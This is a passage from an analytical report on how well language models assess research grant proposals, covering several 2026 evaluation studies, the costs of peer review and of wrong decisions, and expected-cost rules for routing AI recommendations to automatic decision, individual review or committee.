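Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested six open-weight models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation between the models' scores and the experts' was 0.22. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest correlation, 0.33, when given only the title and summary. Its correlation fell to 0.24 when given the full text.

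The sample is too small to show that more text makes a model worse. But if a model does about as well without the methods section, it can't be relying much on close examination of the methods. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". Such guesses may still be useful for sorting applications, but they are a poor basis for rejecting one for weak methods.

Human panels agreed with each other much better in the Swedish competition. In the 26 cases where two panels scored the same proposal, their scores had a correlation of 0.62, although with so few cases the true value could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.81. But in a 1997 study of the same competition, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, so a model that matched the panels perfectly would reproduce that disparity.

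Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, found a way to test a model without relying on expert scores. They took six real computer science proposals to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and planted flaws in them. There were 42 kinds of flaw in six areas:

- **Budget:** inflated or reduced costs, or missing justifications.
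- **Timetable:** unrealistic deadlines, or a project longer than the call allows.
- **Team:** key people removed or replaced.
- **Fit with the call:** changes to the aims of the funding call, so that the proposal no longer matched them.
- **Clarity:** unexplained acronyms, vague methods or missing background.
- **Impact:** irrelevant partners, or missing outcomes.

OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B then reviewed the altered proposals in three ways. It read the whole proposal at once, worked through it in groups of sections, or wrote reviews as five "personas", such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, and combined them. Three other models judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw. A person also judged 50 of the reviews, and two of the three models agreed with that person on all 50.

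On average, the reviews caught 21% of the flaws, counting partial detections as half. The table shows how often each method clearly identified the flaw, with rates calculated from the counts Thorne and colleagues report.

| Planted flaw | Whole proposal | By section | Five personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
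| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

Reviewing section by section was the best method in every area. The five personas used far more computing and did no better than a single reading. Even the figures for fit with the call may be too high, because the researchers tested fit by changing the call document, not the proposal. They suspect that the model noticed wording that is unusual for a funding call rather than a poor fit between the call and the proposal.

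The model never flagged unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that it infers unclear terms from context when it should point them out. A funder could therefore miss a real weakness, since human reviewers often complain about clarity. The model did raise detailed compliance points, such as data protection, that experienced reviewers tend to consider too minor for a panel.

The scores also changed from run to run. When the model read whole proposals, the intraclass correlation was only 0.14, so most of the variation in scores was noise. It rose to 0.50 when the model worked section by section. By the same formula as for reviewers, averaging ten readings of the whole proposal would raise 0.14 to about 0.62, but it would not reveal a flaw that the model misses every time.

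The study tested one small model on six proposals from one university, and some of the planted flaws were artificial, so the results can't establish a general detection rate. But even the best method completely missed more than half of the budget flaws, so a funder shouldn't treat a lack of objections as proof that an application is sound.

### Good proposals lost in screening

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested automated screening, the step where a wrongful rejection is hardest to undo. The screening committee of a national funding programme in India had sent 323 of 959 proposals to expert review. The researchers compared two ways of automating the committee's work. One was a list of keywords that staff had chosen to separate policy-oriented research from technology projects. The other was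 an unnamed large language model that judged whether each proposal's objectives fitted the call.

| | Keyword list | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the committee and kept | 255 | 148 |
| Selected by the committee but lost | 68 | 175 |
| Rejected by the committee but kept | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Share of rejections that were wrong | 12% | 24% |

The language model rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to read. Compared with the keyword list, it rejected 19 more unsuitable proposals but also 107 more suitable ones. Its overall accuracy of 72% is misleading, because rejecting all 959 proposals would have been right 66% of the time.

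Nagarajappa and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure, because experts can still turn down an unsuitable proposal that passes the screen but never see one that it rejects. The committee had judged only that the 175 proposals lost this way deserved full review, so they would not necessarily have won funding.

The study shows that a funder can build a plausible screen with a modern language model and lose most of the suitable proposals, without noticing if it looks only at overall accuracy. It doesn't show that keywords are generally better than language models. Some of the losses may come from the researchers' fixed rules, which excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. The researchers also gave the model only the objectives. And if staff chose the keywords with the committee's past decisions in mind, the list would probably do worse on a new call.

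### Parity with human reviewers

Stanford Impact Labs reached a much more favourable conclusion from its trial, claiming that AI can support decisions "on par with those made by human reviewers" at a tenth of the cost. By its own figures, the cost was closer to a fifteenth, though these don't appear to include the work of building the system.

Parity here means only that, in a test on four years of past decisions, the AI's ranking predicted the funder's later choices as well as the human reviewers' ranking did. The test favoured the reviewers because only proposals they had shortlisted could win, so matching them is a respectable result.

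But the test may have favoured the AI in another way. Its agents produced a literature review for each proposal, and a search about a past proposal could turn up publications or announcements from the funded project. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say whether it prevented this. Its published account also doesn't give the number of funded proposals or a margin of error, which matter in a sample of about 200. Suppose 20 of the 200 had won funding and the AI had shortlisted 15 of them. Its recall would be 75%, but the plausible range would run from about 53% to 89%, so the AI could still be much worse than the reviewers.

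The AI also recommended a somewhat different shortlist. Stanford Impact Labs isn't worried by this because the AI was good at identifying funded projects. But the disagreements were probably mostly about proposals that never received money, and the test could not assess those proposals. Stanford Impact Labs' early analysis suggests that the differences might affect some fields or methods more than others, but the organisation can't yet tell whether that reflects bias or better judgement.

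The evidence is better for using the AI's reports as extra information. In the 2025–26 round, decision-makers saw the reports before they finished the shortlist. The reports included points that reviewers had missed about borderline proposals, and later helped staff choose experts and prepare interview questions. This is the funder's impression, without a comparison group, but it doesn't depend on treating past awards as the right answer.

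Ding and colleagues also report that the model performed as well as human reviewers, using publications as the measure. For each round, they calculated a score that rises when top-ranked proposals lead to more papers. A random order would score about 0.5. For one of the three instruments, the model's ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474. The model did no worse than the reviewers, but neither ranking did better than chance. One reason may be that only accepted proposals could lead to papers, so the comparison left out the weakest ones.

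A single accuracy figure can be uninformative. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system for reviewing proposals for telescope time that correctly identifies 87% of accepted proposals. This figure means little without the share of rejected proposals that the system also recommends, because a system that recommended accepting every proposal would identify 100% of the accepted ones.

### Drafts that reviewers can inspect

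If scores are this uncertain, a funder may benefit more from a model whose reasoning people can check. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe such a system for non-profit grants. They broke a foundation's scoring guide into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 specific checks, such as whether the budget is consistent with the planned activities. For each subcriterion, the software gives the model only the parts of the application that should contain the relevant evidence. The model then records a score, the evidence, strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation for each check. The software combines these records into a score and comment for each criterion.

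A reviewer who doubts a low budget score can open the record and see, for example, that the model found staff costs but no explanation of the cost per participant. The reviewer can then correct that point without rewriting the whole review. The record also shows when an attachment is missing, which makes it easier to tell a weak application from a failure to read the file.

Varapaev and colleagues first compared SAGE with 105 reviews that experts had written of 35 applications before the system existed. The weighted kappa was 0.29, which they call fair, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.49. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more heavily. SAGE's scores were also too high by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

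When the foundation had reviewers assess the same applications again, kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.58. But these reviewers had read SAGE's drafts before scoring, and the drafts' influence may explain some of the increase, so 0.29 is the better guide to SAGE's accuracy. The same problem affects the comparison with a simpler AI system, which reached only 0.33, because the reviewers hadn't seen that system's drafts.

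The researchers also used a language model to match 1,584 claims in SAGE's drafts to the reviewers' comments. Reviewers confirmed 51% of the claims, disputed 19% and didn't mention the other 30%. On average, each application had about 45 claims, of which reviewers disputed about eight. Typical problems included misread figures, evidence filed under the wrong criterion, and too much credit for good intentions. Because each claim points to its evidence, reviewers can find these errors, but checking 45 claims takes time and some reviewers may not bother.

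### Rejecting the weakest and choosing the best

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models could help find the weakest proposals to reject quickly, but consider them too inaccurate to replace experts at the final panel. A rough calculation supports this distinction. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and ranks them with a model whose scores have a 0.26 correlation with reviewers' average scores, as Gemma's did. The figures below assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

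| | Model | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the lowest 200: how many of reviewers' top 200 survive | 179 | 160 |
| Fund the highest 200: how many of reviewers' top 200 win | 64 | 40 |

The model keeps about 90% of the applications that reviewers rate most highly when it is used to reject the lowest fifth, but it selects only about a third of them when it is used to choose the winners. Rejecting the lowest fifth still loses 21 of the reviewers' top 200, so the "la Caixa" Foundation's rule that two people must confirm each rejection makes sense. Some of those 21 may owe their high scores to lucky reviews, but the calculation doesn't show which.

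Human reviewers also agree more easily on weak applications. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of the gap is due to chance, since two reviewers will often agree on a failure by luck when few applications reach the pass mark. But there is similar evidence from project outcomes. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of NIH grants in which review scores helped predict results only for the top 2%. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff, the scores were almost no help.

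Technopolis Group, a consultancy, concludes from other studies that AI agrees with people on clearly strong and clearly weak cases but also struggles with those in between. Past scores from that middle range would give a model little reliable information to learn from or be tested against. If two applications are nearly tied at the funding line, a model's recommendation of one over the other is weak evidence that the recommended one is better.

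### Older models and newer ones

Most of these tests used models far weaker than the best available in late 2026. Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS-20B are small enough to run on modest hardware, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, cheap model even when it was new. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence of what the strongest current models can do. A better model might well catch more budget errors or score more consistently.

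Larger models aren't always better. In the British study, the largest Gemma model beat the smallest, but it also beat two slightly larger models designed to reason step by step. In the Swedish study, the same model beat a version of DeepSeek R1 more than twice its size. Disagreement between reviewers also limits how high the correlation can be. Even a perfect judge of what reviewers in general think would reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with the average score of three reviewers who agree as weakly as those in the British study. A correlation of 0.26 could therefore improve a lot, but there is no reason to expect it to get close to 1.

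The older results are still directly relevant to funders that must run a model on their own computers to meet confidentiality rules and can afford only a small one. Funders that can use stronger models will need to test them on their own past applications, as UKRI plans to do, and repeat the test whenever they change the model or its instructions. In the Indian study, a few fixed exclusion rules may have contributed to the loss of 175 proposals, and a stronger model would not have saved any that those rules removed.

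## What review costs and what errors cost

A model that is wrong 5% of the time may be accurate enough for one scheme and far too inaccurate for another, depending on the cost of checking its recommendations and the harm its mistakes do. For research grants, there are reasonable estimates of the cost of review but much less evidence on the harm errors do.

### What an application costs

The most detailed recent figures come from Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*. They studied four schemes at two of UKRI's research councils, which cover medicine and the physical sciences. They sent applicants one survey about preparing an application and another about their work between submission and decision. Two more went to reviewers and panel members. They contacted 12,617 people between April 2022 and June 2023, and 1,330 (11%) replied.

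Lead applicants typically reported spending 25 days on preparation, and reviewers five hours on a review. The researchers converted these times into costs using average academic salaries, including pension contributions and payroll tax.

| | Average cost per application | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | £18,690 | 76% |
| Applicants' work between submission and decision | £3,051 | 12% |
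| Reviewers | £1,793 | 7% |
| Panel members | £911 | 4% |
| Total | £24,445 | 100% |

Applicants therefore bear 89% of the cost. The total per application is about 3% of the average amount requested, which is £849,000. Since 23% of applications succeed, each award takes about £106,000 of people's time, or 13% of its value, once the time spent on failed applications is included. Reviewers and panels account for about £12,000 of that.

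The 13% figure depends heavily on the success rate, as the economist Christopher Cotton noted when he refereed the study. If only 9.6% of applications succeeded, the same work would cost 30% of the money awarded. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently a funder runs its process.

The estimates are also rough. Only 76 panel members replied, and people who found the process burdensome may have been more likely to reply. The total leaves out the funder's own staff and university research offices. Pollitt and colleagues interviewed 21 research office staff, none of whom had a formal system for tracking the cost of their time. *Invisible Obligations* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2026) examines these hidden costs through interviews with research support leaders. Earlier estimates look similar, at 13% for Britain's research councils in 2006 and 14% for Australia's medical research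 council, but the Australian figure counts only applicants' time.

Cotton's main objection was that writing an application is partly research. Applicants spent 14% of their preparation time on research design and another 14% on background reading and early data analysis, which a funded project would need anyway. The objection holds for applicants who win funding, but the work is useful to the rest only if they can reuse it. Eighty percent of applicants said that applying had sharpened their thinking, but nearly half of the 63 people who wrote comments on benefits in the survey saw none beyond the chance of funding.

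### What screening can save

By the time a model screens an application, the applicant has already spent the £18,690. Rejecting the application then saves at most the other £5,755, or 24% of the total. If a funder receives 1,000 applications and its model rejects the weakest 200, the funding process saves at most £1.15 million out of £24.4 million, or just under 5%. The actual saving would be smaller, because panels already spend little time on the weakest applications and someone may have to confirm each rejection.

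Removing 200 applications cuts reviewing by up to a fifth, so the saving looks larger to a funder that is short of reviewers. Reviewers are probably scarcer than salary costs suggest. According to an LSE blog article (2019) based on reviewers' own estimates, 5% of reviewers do 25% of the reviews.

To save applicants writing time, a funder has to act before they write full applications. It can ask for a short outline first and screen that, as the "la Caixa" Foundation has tried with AI. Similarly, a lottery saves little writing time if everyone must submit a full application to enter. Even outlines can be expensive to write. Pollitt and colleagues cite work on New Zealand's Marsden Fund, where writing accounted for over 80% of the total cost, and first-stage proposals made up three-quarters of that writing cost.

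A funder can also limit who may apply. The European Research Council has lengthened the waiting period for earlier applicants who scored below a set level. Munger's *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* criticises this change for ignoring AI's part in the surge in applications. The rule prevents some wasted writing, but it also makes scoring errors more harmful, because an applicant whose good proposal wrongly gets a low score now loses the next opportunity as well.

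AI may be changing how costs are divided. The surveys began before ChatGPT launched and ended only months after. RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* describes software that can write and submit proposals on its own, which pushes the cost of each extra application towards zero. If preparation became 90% cheaper and nothing else changed, reviewers and panels would account for 35% of the total cost instead of 11%, so screening after submission would save a larger share of it.

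Making it easier to apply also removes a deterrent. Cotton argues that the effort of applying discourages people from submitting proposals with little chance of success. If that effort disappears, funders will have to screen out weak proposals that applicants used to hold back.

### What a wrong decision costs

The most obvious cost of a wrongful approval is money that the funder can't recover. Suppose a foundation pays £40,000 for a training project that never met its conditions. It later recovers £10,000 but spends £3,000 on staff and lawyers to do so. Its loss is £33,000, less the value of any useful training that took place.

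The cost of fraud is harder to estimate because fraudsters adapt. If someone discovers that software approves invoices below £500 without checking the supplier, they can submit dozens of fake ones and tell others. An error rate measured on mostly honest claims is then a poor predictor of future losses. Damage to the funder's reputation is even harder to estimate. A single award to a director's friend may harm it more than many honest projects that fail, and may lead to smaller donations or a lower budget the following year.

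Pollitt and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate by Chalmers and others that 85% of medical research funding goes to waste, and suggest that poor questions and methods could account for up to half of this. The estimate covers the whole research process rather than wrongful approvals alone, and much of the waste occurred despite expert review, so a funder can't use it to work out how much money an extra check would save. A summary of the evidence by CSaP, Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, found that peer review predicts research performance only weakly and is biased against innovative proposals. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer would have avoided every error a model makes.

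The main loss from a wrongful rejection is the project's value, unless another funder supports it. The applicant may also lose a job or have to lay off staff. Coe points out in *Expensive, time consuming, and unpopular* that grants are also a marker of prestige, so a refusal can harm a career even if the research continues. If the applicant appeals, both sides spend more time on the case. An automatic rejection also deprives the applicant of reviewers' comments, which 61% of applicants in the British surveys said strengthened their ideas.

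Funders rarely see these losses, because they learn nothing more about a rejected project unless the applicant appeals. Many applicants don't appeal, because they don't know the decision was wrong or don't want to annoy a funder they may need again.

A funder's records can badly understate wrongful rejections relative to wrongful approvals. Suppose a funder makes 50 of each in a year. Monitoring reveals 30 of the wrongful approvals, while two wrongly rejected applicants win appeals. The records then show 15 times as many wrongful approvals as wrongful rejections. If the funder uses those records to decide which recommendations need review, it will check approvals closely and review too few rejections.

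### Fixed budgets and entitlements

The cost of an error also depends on whether the scheme is a competition or an entitlement.

| | Competition with a fixed budget | Entitlement scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval | Another applicant loses the award, but total spending is unchanged | Spending rises by the amount paid, less any money recovered |
| Wrongful rejection | The next applicant in line gets the award | An eligible claimant goes without, and spending falls |

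The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships are an extreme example of the first kind. In the 2025 round, 1,610 of 16,836 eligible applications won funding from a budget of €404.3 million (Strupler, 2026, *The MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 Evaluation Report*). Some applications that scored as high as 97 out of 100 went unfunded, Science|Business reports in *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. A wrongful approval in that round would have denied another applicant a fellowship worth about €251,000 on average.

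When a funder chooses the wrong project, the loss to research is the difference in value between that project and the one it displaced. If the two are almost equally good, the mistake does little harm to research, though it matters a great deal to the rejected applicant. If the funded project is a fraud, the loss is the full value of the displaced project. Recovering the money helps only if the funder can still offer it to the next applicant in line, who may have taken another job by then.

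In an entitlement scheme, a wrongful rejection saves the funder money, so the budget gives it little reason to look for such errors.

Small claims are the best candidates for automatic approval in such a scheme, because a wrongful approval doesn't displace another applicant. Suppose a department receives 10,000 claims for £200 each. Checking them all manually, at £25 per claim, costs £250,000. If 2% of the claims are wrong and the department recovers nothing, paying them all automatically loses £40,000. But the scheme has no fixed budget to limit losses if people learn to exploit it. If 30% of the claims are wrong, the department loses £600,000. A cap on total automatic payments, beyond which staff start checking claims, would limit the loss.

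Automatic approval is much harder to justify in a competition, because the model has to identify applications that are better than the ones they would displace, which is harder than identifying ones that are good enough. It also saves little work, because few applications win. If the EU had automatically approved a tenth of its winners in 2025, reviewers would have had 161 fewer applications to read, or less than 1% of the total.

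### The cost of delay

Review also takes time. Times Higher Education reports that UKRI took a median of 195 days to process applicant-led bids in 2025–26, and its target is 90 days. While applicants wait, a researcher's contract may run out or a key member of staff may leave.

If a year's delay reduces a project's value by 3.5%, a delay of 105 days costs a £500,000 project about £5,000. With a success rate of 23%, that is about £1,160 for each application received, compared with £1,793 for reviewers. The loss would be far larger for research on an epidemic that may be over in a year. A three-month delay in paying an £8,000 subsidy costs a farmer £200 if they have to borrow the money through an overdraft at 10%.

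Delay affects everyone in the queue, including applicants who will be rejected. A correct automatic rejection can help those applicants by letting them apply elsewhere sooner.

Removing a review may not make the process much faster, though. If a review takes five hours, reading accounts for only a small part of 195 days. Finding willing reviewers and waiting for the next panel meeting may take much longer. The EU received 65% more fellowship applications in 2025 than in 2024, but Strupler reports that the evaluation still finished on schedule, about five months after the deadline. A funder should find out which step is delaying decisions before it removes a check to save time.

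It could also speed things up by giving applicants less time to answer reviewers, but that would shift the burden to them. Applicants in the British surveys already complained about deadlines as short as a week, which forced some to work through school holidays.

### How many weak applications are left

The savings from screening also depend on how many applications are weak. Rees and Wilsdon put the share at only 5% in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Times Higher Education reports the 2025 figure alongside their analysis of 12 funders but doesn't make clear which of those funders it covers.

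The figure almost certainly describes only the EU's postdoctoral fellowships. Bulla and Mikula's *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* gives the same percentages for that scheme, where the threshold is a score of 70%. The figure is therefore poor evidence of a general fall in weak applications across the 12 funders. Bulla and Mikula link the change to applicants' use of AI, which they think has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance. If they are right, some weak projects now score above 70%, and a model that reads the same polished text may miss them too.

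The change greatly reduces how much review work a screen can save in the EU scheme. If 20% of the 10,360 applications in 2024 were below the threshold, a perfect screen would have removed about 2,070. In 2025 it would have removed about 840, leaving nearly ten applications for each fellowship.

An imperfect screen would do worse. If a model rejected 80% of applications below the threshold and 5% of those above it, about one in five of its rejections in the 2024 pool would be mistakes. In the 2025 pool, more than half would be, because that pool has so many more applications above the threshold.

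The EU could save more by also rejecting applications that pass the threshold but have no realistic chance of funding. A proposal that scores 75 won't be funded if others scoring 97 are turned down. But the share of proposals scoring below 70% doesn't show how many score in the 70s or 80s, and a model would have to identify those proposals without removing some that reviewers would score at 98.

Other funders may still receive many weak applications. Times Higher Education's *Stay realistic on research grant prospects, UK universities urged* (2025) describes a round in which Britain's Economic and Social Research Council rejected most of the 595 applications on quality grounds. The council's quality standard may differ from the EU's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a good screen could have saved a far larger share of the reviewing there than the 5% it could save the EU.

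## Setting the cut-offs between the three routes

More review is worth paying for when the errors it is likely to catch would cost more than the review. The earlier comparison of a village hall, a consortium and a researcher used cut-offs of £500 and £5,000 without explaining where they came from. A funder can work out its own cut-offs from the cost of an individual check, the cost of a committee, and the share of errors that each catches.

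### The expected-cost rule

Let *q* be the probability that an AI recommendation is wrong, and *L* the loss if it is wrong and takes effect. Without review, the expected loss is *qL*. An individual check costs *c*₁ and catches a share *d*₁ of errors. A committee review costs *c*₂ and catches a share *d*₂. We assume for now that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation and that caught errors do no harm.

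| Route | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Automatic decision | *qL* |
| Check by an individual reviewer | *c*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*qL* |
| Committee sign-off | *c*₂ + (1 − *d*₂)*qL* |

An individual check reduces the expected loss by *d*₁*qL* and costs *c*₁, so it pays when

*qL* > *c*₁ / *d*₁.

Using a committee instead of an individual reduces the expected loss by a further (*d*₂ − *d*₁)*qL* and costs an extra *c*₂ − *c*₁. It pays when

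*qL* > (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*d*₂ − *d*₁).

In an invented example, an individual check costs £100 and catches 60% of errors, while a committee costs £1,500 and catches 80%. The lower cut-off is £100 / 0.6, or about £167. The upper one is £1,400 / 0.2, or £7,000. Recommendations with an expected loss below £167 take effect automatically, those between £167 and £7,000 go to a reviewer, and the rest go to a committee.

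A funder that compared the committee with no review would get a very different cut-off, because the committee would then be worth its cost above £1,875 (1,500 / 0.8). But a £100 reviewer would catch most of the errors the committee catches, so the extra £1,400 raises the share of errors caught by only 20 percentage points.

The upper cut-off also depends heavily on the estimated share of errors that a committee catches. If the true figure is 70%, the cut-off doubles to £14,000, and if it is 90%, the cut-off falls to about £4,700. Most funders don't know this figure to within ten percentage points, so they should treat the upper cut-off as approximate.

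### When a route disappears

The individual route is worth having only if *c*₁/*d*₁ is lower than *c*₂/*d*₂, meaning that an individual check costs less than a committee relative to the share of errors each catches. Otherwise cases should go straight from automatic decision to committee once their expected loss exceeds *c*₂/*d*₂. With the invented figures, the individual route would not be worth having if a check cost £1,125 or more, or if individual reviewers caught only about 5% of errors. The committee route is not worth having if committees cost more than individual checks and catch no more errors.

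The middle route, review without a panel, may be of little use for research grants. In the British cost study, reviewers cost £1,793 per application and panel members only £911 more. If the reviewers alone caught 60% of errors and the full process caught 80%, the middle route would cover only recommendations with an expected loss from error between about £2,990 and £4,560. Few decisions would be automatic either, because even if an error wasted only a tenth of the average £849,000 request, the recommendation's chance of being wrong would have to be below 3.5%.

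### Routing six awards

The table applies the £167 and £7,000 cut-offs to six invented recommendations. For simplicity, the loss from an error is the whole award. The lowest expected cost in each row is in bold.

| Award | Chance of error | Automatic | Reviewer | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 for travel | 10% | **£50** | £120 | £1,510 |
| £3,000 for equipment | 5% | **£150** | £160 | £1,530 |
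| £3,000 for equipment | 20% | £600 | **£340** | £1,620 |
| £50,000 for a community project | 4% | £2,000 | **£900** | £1,900 |
| £50,000 for a community project | 20% | £10,000 | £4,100 | **£3,500** |
| £1 million for a research centre | 0.5% | £5,000 | **£2,100** | £2,500 |

The route depends on both size and confidence. The research centre gets less review than one of the community projects because the model's confidence is much higher for the centre. The case in the second row is almost a tie, so it hardly matters which route it takes. Mistakes near a cut-off do little harm, so a funder gains more from finding cases that are far from the correct route.

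The rule also shows how reliable a model must be before it can decide alone. Its chance of error must be below 0.33% for a £50,000 loss and below about 0.017% for a £1 million loss. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no errors in *n* test cases, a funder can be 95% sure that its error rate is below 3/*n*. To justify automatic decisions, the funder would need about 900 similar cases without an error at £50,000 and 18,000 at £1 million, and few funders could assemble that many comparable £1 million cases.

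### Reviewers who introduce errors

Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. Let *e*₁ be the probability that an individual does this when the recommendation is right, and suppose that the resulting error also costs *L*. The check then adds an expected loss of *e*₁(1 − *q*)*L*, and it pays only when

*q* > (*c*₁/*L* + *e*₁) / (*d*₁ + *e*₁).

For a very large award, *c*₁/*L* is close to zero, but the cut-off does not fall below *e*₁/(*d*₁ + *e*₁). If reviewers catch 60% of errors and overturn 2% of correct recommendations, that limit is 3.2%. When the model's chance of error is below that limit, their review does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing.

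The next table shows how the cut-offs change if individuals overturn 2% of correct recommendations and committees overturn 1%. The cut-offs are now probabilities of error, because a single expected-loss figure no longer works for awards of every size.

| Loss if wrong | Reviewers introduce no errors | Reviewers introduce errors |
|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | Reviewer above 5.6%; never committee | Reviewer above 8.6%; never committee |
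| £50,000 | Reviewer above 0.33%; committee above 14% | Reviewer above 3.5%; committee above 9.5% |
| £1 million | Reviewer above 0.017%; committee above 0.7% | Committee above 1.4%; never reviewer |

Because the committee introduces fewer errors than an individual reviewer, it now handles some of the cases that would have gone to the reviewer, and all of them for the largest awards. The £1 million research centre, which has a 0.5% chance of error, would now be decided automatically. This result is uncomfortable and depends entirely on the 0.5% being right. A funder that has not tested the model on thousands of similar cases should doubt that probability before it cancels the review.

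Errors that reviewers introduce also matter less when they are easy to correct. If a model recommends rejecting an application at the first screening and a reviewer wrongly keeps it, the loss is the time experts spend reading one more weak application rather than the value of an award. Checks on early rejections are therefore worthwhile at lower probabilities of model error than the table suggests.

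### Chow's reject option

The rule for a single reviewer extends one from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a recognition system to trade errors against "rejects", the cases it declines to decide. "Reject" here means handing over the case, not refusing an application. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the general rule that the system hands over a case when its expected loss exceeds a fixed cost of handing over. This is the same as the rule above when a reviewer catches every error (*d*₁ = 1).

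If an error counts as a loss of 1 and handing the case to a reviewer counts as a loss of 0.2, a system choosing between two answers decides the case itself when it gives either answer a probability above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether that probability is 88% or 96%. A funder therefore needs the probabilities to be most accurate near the cut-offs.

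A high chance of error also doesn't always mean a high expected loss. In a competition with a fixed budget, a model's recommendations are least certain for applications close to the funding line, where a mistake does little harm to research. A proposal well below the line may deserve more attention if there is a small chance that the model has badly underrated an outstanding idea.

Funders may be reluctant to weigh the harm of a wrongful rejection against the work of reviewing a case, especially if applicants bear the harm and staff do the work. Franc and colleagues note that the two are hard to weigh explicitly when they are measured in different units. They analyse two alternatives. A funder can set the highest average loss it will accept among automatic decisions and automate as many as it can within that limit, or it can fix the share of cases to automate and minimise the losses among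 them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which automates decisions below some level of expected loss and sends those above it to human review.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the share of cases sent to reviewers when the price of a review is unclear and reviewers can handle only a limited number. A cap still implies a price. Suppose a funder reviews the riskiest 20% of its recommendations, and the least risky of these has an expected loss of £600. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the funder is treating a review as worth £360. It can use this figure to judge whether the cap is sensible.

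In other versions, such as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of handing over a case can vary, as it would if one application ran to five pages and another to eighty. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a way to limit the handover rate separately for each class. A funder could use it to guarantee recommended rejections a share of reviewers' time.

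### Learning to defer

Chow's rule is based only on the chance that the machine is wrong, so it would send a difficult statistical proposal to a reviewer even if that reviewer knew no statistics. In learning to defer, the system also estimates whether the reviewer would do better. Madras and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018 as a criticism of methods that ignore the reviewer's performance, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024).

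In its basic form, the system hands over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. When the check is free, this is the same as the condition for introduced errors. When the check costs money, the lower cut-off also depends on how well the reviewer suits the case. If a reviewer costs £100 and catches 80% of errors in budgets but 10% of errors in statistical methods, the cut-off is £125 for budget questions and £1,000 for statistical ones.

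Assigning each case to the best reviewer for it can fail, because one excellent reviewer may be the best choice for every case. Suppose two reviewers can each take one more case. The table shows the expected saving from each possible match, again with invented figures.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewer | £3,200 | £2,250 |
| Junior reviewer | £2,800 | £600 |

If the senior reviewer takes case A, where she saves most, the junior reviewer is left with case B and they save £3,800 between them. If they swap, they save £5,050, so the funder has to choose all the assignments together.

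Alves and colleagues built a system that does this with two models. One estimates the right answer, and the other estimates how likely each expert is to be correct on each case. A solver then finds the assignments that minimise the total harm from errors while keeping to each person's workload for the day or other period. The second model needs only one expert's past decision per case, whereas most earlier methods for teams needed every expert to have judged every case. Its training also gives more weight to whichever mistake is worse, a wrongful approval or a wrongful rejection.

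The researchers tested the system on artificial bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Because they created the analysts' patterns of error, the result shows that the system can learn such patterns where they exist. Real reviewers' errors may be harder to predict. Each simulated analyst also supplied about 2,900 past decisions, far more than a scientist who reviews five proposals a year ever will. A subsidy office whose staff check claims every day is a more realistic place to try the system. For research grants, a funder could estimate accuracy for groups of reviewers, such as statisticians or clinicians, but it would still have to decide which past reviews were correct. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a way to train such systems with fewer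 expert judgements.

Alves and colleagues also argue against training the model and the handover rule together, because the model can then fail to learn how to handle the difficult cases that go to people. If half the reviewers are on holiday, the model has to decide those cases itself.

### When reviewers run short

The £167 cut-off holds only if a funder can always buy another check for £100. In practice, a funding office has a limited number of reviewers, so checking one case leaves less time for others. This scarcity effectively adds *s* to the cost of each check, which raises the lower cut-off to (*c*₁ + *s*) / *d*₁.

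Suppose reviewers can do 400 checks a month, and the funder normally receives 1,000 recommendations with the expected losses below. The value of a check is 60% of the expected loss, minus the £100 cost.

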